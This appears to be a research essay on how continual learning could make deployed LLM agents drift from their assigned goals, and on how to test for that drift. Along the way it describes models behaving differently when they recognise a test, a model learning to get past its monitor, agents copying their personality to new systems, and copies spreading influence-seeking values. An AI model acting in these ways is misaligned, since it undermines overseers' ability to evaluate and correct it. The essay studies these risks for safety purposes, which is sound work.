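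The 2026 essay sequence "Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents" gives the most detailed argument for expecting drift when weight updates are kept. Its third essay, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three ways an agent's goals could change after release.

First, developers lose control over the training data. During post-training, they can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour and mix in examples that teach good character. An agent that learns on the job trains on whatever the job involves. The essay compares this with people who are paid by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time. A coding assistant that learned from accepted edits might similarly come to favour edits that look finished over correct ones.

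Some evidence supports this argument. Composer's broken tool calls show that a reward from real use can teach an unwanted habit, and the experiments on emergent misalignment show that narrow training can have broad effects. It is much less certain whether ordinary jobs would cause such effects, because those experiments used deliberately harmful data.

The second mechanism is reflection. An agent may notice that two of its goals conflict, or meet a situation that its instructions don't cover, and work out which goal should come first. The researcher Richard Ngo uses the term "value systematization" for learning to treat earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. His main example is a person who starts with common-sense morality and becomes a utilitarian. A frozen-weight model can reason this way too, but it loses its conclusions when the chat ends unless it writes them to a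 memory file. An agent that keeps its weight updates could carry its conclusions into every later task.

This argument depends on whether an agent that questions its methods will also question its highest goals. One reason the essay gives for thinking so is that developers may encourage it. In its constitution for Claude, for example, Anthropic hopes that Claude will reflect on its core values and come to endorse them. According to the essay, other researchers disagree about what would set off this kind of value change, and the change could be an improvement, such as extending moral concern to animals.

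Finally, goals could spread between copies of a model. Several Claude Code agents can already share one file of instructions, and future agents might share a memory bank or even weight updates. The researcher Alex Mallen argues that such sharing favours values that seek long-term influence, because a copy with those values has a reason to pass them on, while a copy that aims only to finish its task does not. In Menon and colleagues' experiments, models continued another agent's drift after just reading its transcript, so a shared record may be enough to spread drift. The experiments don't test Mallen's argument, however, because those models were not trying to influence each other.

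The three mechanisms could also reinforce each other. An agent might pick up a questionable goal from its work, turn it into a general principle by reflecting on it, and then pass it on to other copies.

### Will developers choose bounded and legible updates?

According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, all these risks are much worse when updates are neither bounded nor legible. Bounded updates limit how far the model can move, and legible updates let people see what it has learned, as they can with a text file.

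An update can be bounded or readable without being both. A small adapter with a capped size is hard to read, while a notes file is easy to read, at least at first, but can grow without limit. A cap on size also protects less than it seems to, because Rao and colleagues produced broad misalignment with a single rank-one adapter.

According to the essay, AI companies are somewhat unlikely to publicly release agents with unbounded, opaque updates, because they can see the risks and text-based memory may be good enough to automate most office work. Companies could keep unbounded learners in-house and release tested snapshots. But open-source developers would probably release unbounded agents anyway, and if those agents were much more capable, other companies might follow.

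The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, whom the essay quotes at length, doubts that text would be enough for open-ended continual learning, by which he means inventing new fields, and then further fields that build on them, without human input. He believes that this is "simply impossible in LLMs". If he is wrong, he expects it to require continual changes to the weights, because language models struggle with large bodies of interrelated ideas unlike anything in their training. Solving a famous open problem would not refute him, since a problem can be very hard without requiring centuries of new concepts. The essay partly agrees, and suggests that unbounded weight updates might be necessary for the hardest research in mathematics or cancer.

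If both views are right, the riskiest updates would appear first inside AI companies, where outsiders are least able to measure drift. Office assistants would mostly learn through text, and the findings from frozen-weight models would still apply to them fairly directly.

Text has its own disadvantage. If everything an agent has learned is in ordinary files, the agent can copy its personality to a new system without stealing any weights. According to the essay, opaque shared memories are still the greater danger.

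### How an evaluation goes out of date

If weight updates carry over from one interaction to the next, an evaluation gradually goes out of date. The Oxford essay compares this to a half-life, because each interaction may make the evaluators' report slightly less accurate. Nobody has measured how fast this happens in a deployed assistant.

Besides the gradual loss of refusals, the Oxford essay describes a change in capabilities. Its hypothetical CodeBot works with security researchers who have good reasons to discuss vulnerabilities, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Nobody attacked it or trained it to do this, but an earlier test that found only limited hacking ability is out of date. Developers who removed dangerous material from the pre-training data would face the same problem, because the model could learn that material later. An attacker could supply it piece by piece, which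 is harder for a filter to detect than a complete dataset.

A model might also learn to behave more cautiously when a conversation looks like a test. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor describes something similar in ordinary training, where the model can sometimes recognise a simulated environment and behaves differently there than in production. If a model learns from its tests, testing it more often could make this worse. Evaluators could avoid this by testing a copy and discarding its updates.

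Testing a copy does not solve the problem of the missing history h. Developers could fill a memory with invented sessions before release, but months of real work, in which each event led to the next, would be hard to imitate. They could instead regularly test copies from deployment, but this would take considerable resources. The keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* extends the concern to alignment methods, many of which also assume a single, static base model.

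As a precaution, a system could hold back each update until a monitor had approved the output it came from, so the model would never train on rejected outputs. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that this would reduce capability only slightly. Developers would have to keep the monitor's scores out of the model's training text, because a model that learned from them would in effect be training to get past the monitor.

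## How could the transfer of a drift finding be tested?

Researchers could test transfer directly by giving the same drift task to a frozen-weight model and a matched weight-updating one. They would then remove either the session's text or its weight updates to see which the drift depends on. The test requires a weight-updating model with alignment training, which few published designs provide.

### Why direct tests are scarce

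Most weight-updating designs come from research on long texts. Their developers usually train small base models and measure prediction or retrieval. A base model hasn't been trained to refuse requests or follow a system prompt, so it can't be used to test whether refusals weaken, and it is a poor subject for a goal-drift task.

Retrofit methods could help, since they add updates to existing models. But *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* used four base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and it leaves tests of factuality and robustness to future work. Antonelli and colleagues studied refusals under per-request adaptation, but not whether a model keeps to a goal over a long session.

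The largest commercial models offer little direct evidence either. NeurIPS's *Workshop on Towards Test-Time Continual Learning Agents* (2026) describes today's frontier models as frozen at deployment. Even benchmarks for continual learning may not test weight updates. AI Engineer's *Continual Learning* reports that the first version of Continual Learning Bench compared stored conversations, shortened histories, retrieved memories and notepads, but no methods that update weights.

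### A nearly matched pair

Some recent open models are a partial exception. Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, for example, combine attention with layers from the DeltaNet family. Each of these layers keeps a matrix S that maps keys to values. *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) describes the basic DeltaNet update as one gradient step per token:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ − βₜ∇ℓₜ(Sₜ₋₁), where ℓₜ(S) = ½||Skₜ − vₜ||²

This is nearly the same inner loop as in TTT-Linear, with a batch size of one token. Gated DeltaNet adds decay. Under a broad definition that counts S as weights, post-trained models with test-time updates already exist, although many researchers would call S a hidden state.

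Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, built such a model to compare with an ordinary transformer, Olmo 3 7B. They replaced Olmo 3's sliding-window attention layers, three quarters of the total, with Gated DeltaNet layers. The two models have 7.0 and 6.8 billion parameters, and both were trained on the same data during instruction tuning and the preference training that followed.

The match isn't perfect. Merrill and colleagues added examples of tool use to an earlier stage of the hybrid's post-training, which could matter in a task where an agent places trades. After preference training, the hybrid scored 13.0 points higher on a test of chat quality but 12.0 points lower on difficult reasoning tasks. If it drifted more than Olmo 3, weaker reasoning could be the cause. The result would also provide little evidence about end-to-end designs, which update MLP layers.

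Researchers could make a more closely matched pair of models from a single base model. They would train two copies on the same long documents, one with test-time updates and one without, then give both the same post-training, with updates still running in the first copy. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* already includes the first half of this comparison, because its main baseline received the same extra training without updates.

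### An experiment with four conditions

The stock-trading task of Arike and colleagues would suit such a pair. The agent receives a system prompt to minimise emissions, then a later message to maximise profit for 32 steps and then return to its original goal. The experimenters give both models the same recorded history of these steps, then copy each model's session several times and let each copy trade for ten more steps.

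Every copy keeps the original system prompt, since an agent with no assigned goal can't drift from one. Every copy starts the test with the same new portfolio, so it can't get a high drift score just by inheriting the wrong stocks. The experimenters pause the updates during the test so that the test doesn't change the weights.

For each copy, the researchers either leave the history in the context or remove it, along with its cached keys and values. They also either keep the adapted weights or restore the starting ones. The frozen model's weights haven't changed, so it needs only two conditions, with and without the history.

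All the scores in this table are invented. They show two possible outcomes for the updating model.

| Condition | Frozen model | Updating model, outcome A | Updating model, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| History in context, adapted weights kept | – | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| History in context, weights reset | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| History removed, adapted weights kept | – | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| History removed, weights reset | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

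The last row shows how far each model strays without any history (the baseline). In outcome A, the context alone adds 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, close to the 0.27 it adds in the frozen model. The weights alone add 0.18 − 0.05 = 0.13. Together they add 0.41, slightly more than the sum of their separate effects. The finding from the frozen model also holds for the updating model, and the updates are a second source of drift.

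In outcome B, the updating model drifts exactly as much as the frozen one when it has both its history and its adapted weights, but the context alone adds only 0.05, while the weights alone add 0.22. A researcher who ran only the combined condition would conclude that the finding transfers and miss the difference in mechanism. Because of that difference, a remedy that works for one model may fail for the other. Clearing the context brings the frozen model back to 0.05 but leaves the updating model at 0.27 until someone also resets its weights.

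Updates could also reduce drift. If the fast weights preserved the emissions goal better than attention did, the model would drift less with its adapted weights than after a reset.

The experiment would need many runs. If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the difference between two conditions would be 0.2 × √(2/n), with n runs per condition. With ten runs per condition it would be about 0.09, so an effect of 0.13 would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 100 it would be about 0.03. The experimenters should also publish the full distribution of scores, because a few disastrous runs can account for most of an average, as they did in the self-training experiments of Luo and colleagues.

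A recorded history gives both models the same text, but it leaves out the self-training loop because neither model generated that text. In a second version of the test, each model could generate its own history. This version could show how much drift the loop produces, but it would be less useful for comparing the models because their histories would differ.

### What the controls can miss

Some of the drift might come from updating on any long text. The experimenters could check this with a *neutral history* of equal length, such as a record of trading without the temporary goal. Suppose the updating model in outcome A scored 0.09 after this history, with the text removed and the weights kept. Then 0.04 of the 0.13 would be a general effect of updating, and the profit-seeking history would account for the other 0.09.

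Histories of equal length may not produce equal updates, because predictable text gives small gradients and bland filler might barely change the weights. The experimenters could match the size of the weight changes instead, but size is a poor guide to their effect on behaviour. Neutral text is also hard to find, since even unrelated coding sessions produced persona drift in Ding and colleagues' experiments.

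In a second control, the model reads the real history with the inner loop's step size set to zero. This differs from resetting the weights afterwards, because a reset leaves cached keys and values that the model computed with altered weights. If the score in outcome A were 0.27 with a zero step size and 0.30 after a reset, those keys and values would account for about 0.03 of the score.

Setting the step size to zero also removes whatever the updates helped the model remember. An end-to-end model could then use little beyond its last 8,000 tokens, so it might drift less only because it had lost most of the history. The control would be worse in Olmo Hybrid, because three quarters of the layers would have no way to pass information between tokens. In Merrill and colleagues' formula, β scales only the term that erases old values, so the experimenters would also have to switch off the term that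 writes new ones, and the matrix, which starts at zero, would stay there. The control works best for retrofitted models with full attention, because they can still read the whole history.

The third control is to *score degenerate text separately*, because an agent that produces gibberish gets the maximum drift score of 1 in this task. Suppose 100 runs average 0.18. All of them might have drifted slightly, or 12 might have produced gibberish while the other 88 averaged 0.07. In the second case, the coherent agents would have drifted barely more than the baseline.

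The experimenters could therefore report how many runs contained valid trades and how many consisted mostly of repeated phrases. *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for models that improve themselves, separates drift into changes in meaning, vocabulary, format and the overall distribution of outputs. These measures could help identify broken runs, but none shows directly whether an agent is pursuing its assigned goal.

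Leaving out runs in which the agent's text broke down could make the updating model look safer than it is, because some of those agents may have abandoned the goal first. Milder damage could also pass unnoticed, since an agent that can no longer compare emissions figures might buy the wrong stocks and still explain its choices fluently. A short quiz on the figures, with no competing goals, would catch some of these cases.

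### Evidence after the context is gone

The condition that removes the history but keeps the weights is also central to a debate about memory. Song, Chen and colleagues argue in *Deployment-Memory LLM Test-Time Training Should Require Behavioral Evidence Beyond Perplexity* (2026) that better prediction doesn't show that a model has learned something it can use later. After an update, a model may predict the next passage better just because it has picked up the topic and vocabulary. Developers who claim that a model remembers its users should remove the original text and test the model's later behaviour.

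Song and colleagues sort evidence into three levels: that a method improves performance on the current text or task, that it stores information in the model's state, or that it changes later behaviour after the model has seen a piece of information only once or a few times. All 18 methods they classified fell into the first two levels. One author did the classification, and the paper does not present it as a systematic review.

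In a small experiment, they also gave three Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, made-up facts about access codes, took one LoRA training step on each fact, and removed the text. The loss on the correct answer fell by 0.50 to 0.67 nats for direct questions. But none of the models produced the right code in any of 48 tests, which included direct, reworded and delayed questions.

A stronger update to the smallest model raised direct recall to 72.9% but cut the share of unrelated tests it passed from 97.9% to 9.7%. An experimenter who strengthened the updates until they had a visible effect might therefore damage the model and mistake the damage for drift.

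Song and colleagues accept perplexity as a measure of behaviour for continuous text, since predicting text is what language models do, but not for an assistant that has to recall one remark from last week. Some may prefer to store such remarks in an external memory, which Song and colleagues consider a reason to compare that method with weight updates on the same information. In their tests, a simple text memory answered all 48 questions under easy conditions, but the retrieval step failed every time in a harder version with misleading, similarly worded entries.

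Their standard suits claims about lasting drift, but a failure to recall a fact would not show that drift is absent. The models always gave their single most likely answer, which can hide a change in probabilities. A fall of 0.5 nats in negative log-probability multiplies a probability by about 1.65. If an update raised a coding assistant's 1% chance of making an out-of-scope edit by this factor, its most likely action would stay the same. But over 1,000 edits with ordinary sampling, we would expect about 16 out-of-scope edits instead of 10. A drift test should therefore sample many actions or measure their probabilities directly.

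### Testing a trajectory instead of a snapshot

The four-condition experiment tests a model after one history of one length. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should track a learning system's changes over time to find out which behaviours it can reach, how likely it is to reach them, and which ones a particular copy is moving towards.

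One proposal is to let copies of a system learn over many sessions in sandboxes. Evaluators could write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to the system, or let the system choose its own next input. At regular intervals, they would pause learning and measure the system's capabilities and tendencies. They could also use the results to train a monitor that predicts the system's later behavior from its present state and upcoming inputs.

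On the trading task, this would mean running all four conditions after, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 updates. A single early test could have missed most of the damage in Luo and colleagues' closed loops, and a single late test can understate damage that occurred earlier. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) tested four models at several points during fine-tuning and found that some traits, such as sycophancy, got worse early and then partly recovered.

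*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends varying the order of events, the pauses between sessions and the memory settings. It also says that simulated users can help evaluators find risky patterns, but warns that simulated distress or trust doesn't show how real people would be affected. In a drift test, an unrealistic user could also teach the model habits that real users wouldn't.

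Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss two more basic obstacles. One is chaos, where tiny differences grow until prediction fails. Suppose two copies of a model differ slightly and each update multiplies the difference by 1.05. After 100 updates, the difference is about 130 times as large. If each update multiplies it by 0.95, less than 1% of the difference remains. Evaluators can demonstrate chaos with one pair of diverging copies, but they can't rule it out by finding pairs that stay close.

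The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable patterns of behaviour, and which one it settles into may depend on its history. Every copy tested in a sandbox might settle into a harmless pattern, while a rare sequence of real inputs in deployment leads to a harmful one.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest reducing these problems with update rules that shrink differences, limits on how much experience a system accumulates, and monitors that pause or reverse learning when it becomes hard to predict. The rule described earlier, which pulls a memory back toward its starting value by 1% per step, shrinks differences if both copies receive the same updates. In a real model the updates depend on the current weights, so the differences may not shrink. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding both obstacles in a general-purpose system may be impossible, but think only experiments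 can settle this.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) adds that a self-modifying agent's learning algorithm can also change. Trajectory tests would become less informative if the algorithm changed after they were run.

### Are present-day systems good proxies?

Researchers disagree about how much they can learn before suitable weight-updating models are widely available. Pacchiardi and colleagues want to start with existing systems that learn through context or stored text. Evaluators could build sandboxes, check whether their forecasts hold, and advise developers on which designs are easier to test. Fine-tuning can also reveal useful patterns. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* found that alignment drifted throughout training and that a stronger KL penalty, which keeps a model's outputs close to the original's, generally reduced the drift. Developers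 could try a similar penalty on test-time updates.

Sceptics reply that nobody knows which form of continual learning will become common, so results from current systems may not apply to future ones. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), for example, studies models that edit their own weights and includes a test in which a model repairs a damaged copy of itself. Neither a notes file nor repeated fine-tuning closely resembles this kind of self-editing. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses cautious optimism that ordinary audits will be good enough for systems whose learning is text-based and sufficiently bounded, but doesn't extend this optimism to unbounded weight updates.

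The value of a proxy depends on the question. Experiments with notes files can show that an agent may reinforce its own mistakes, but not how quickly this would happen in fast weights. They also give evaluators practice in running long tests. Fine-tuning is a better proxy for per-request adaptation than for a key-value layer.

Researchers could test how well two proxies predict drift in an updating model of a particular design. One proxy would be a frozen model that keeps notes, and the other would be a fine-tuned copy of the frozen model. All three systems would be given the same six trading histories. Before testing the updating model, researchers would publish a ranking of the histories by the drift they caused in each proxy. Six histories can be ranked in 720 ways, so a close match between a proxy's ranking and the updating model's would be unlikely by chance. A close match would suggest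 that the proxy can identify risky histories for that design, even if its drift scores were too high or too low.
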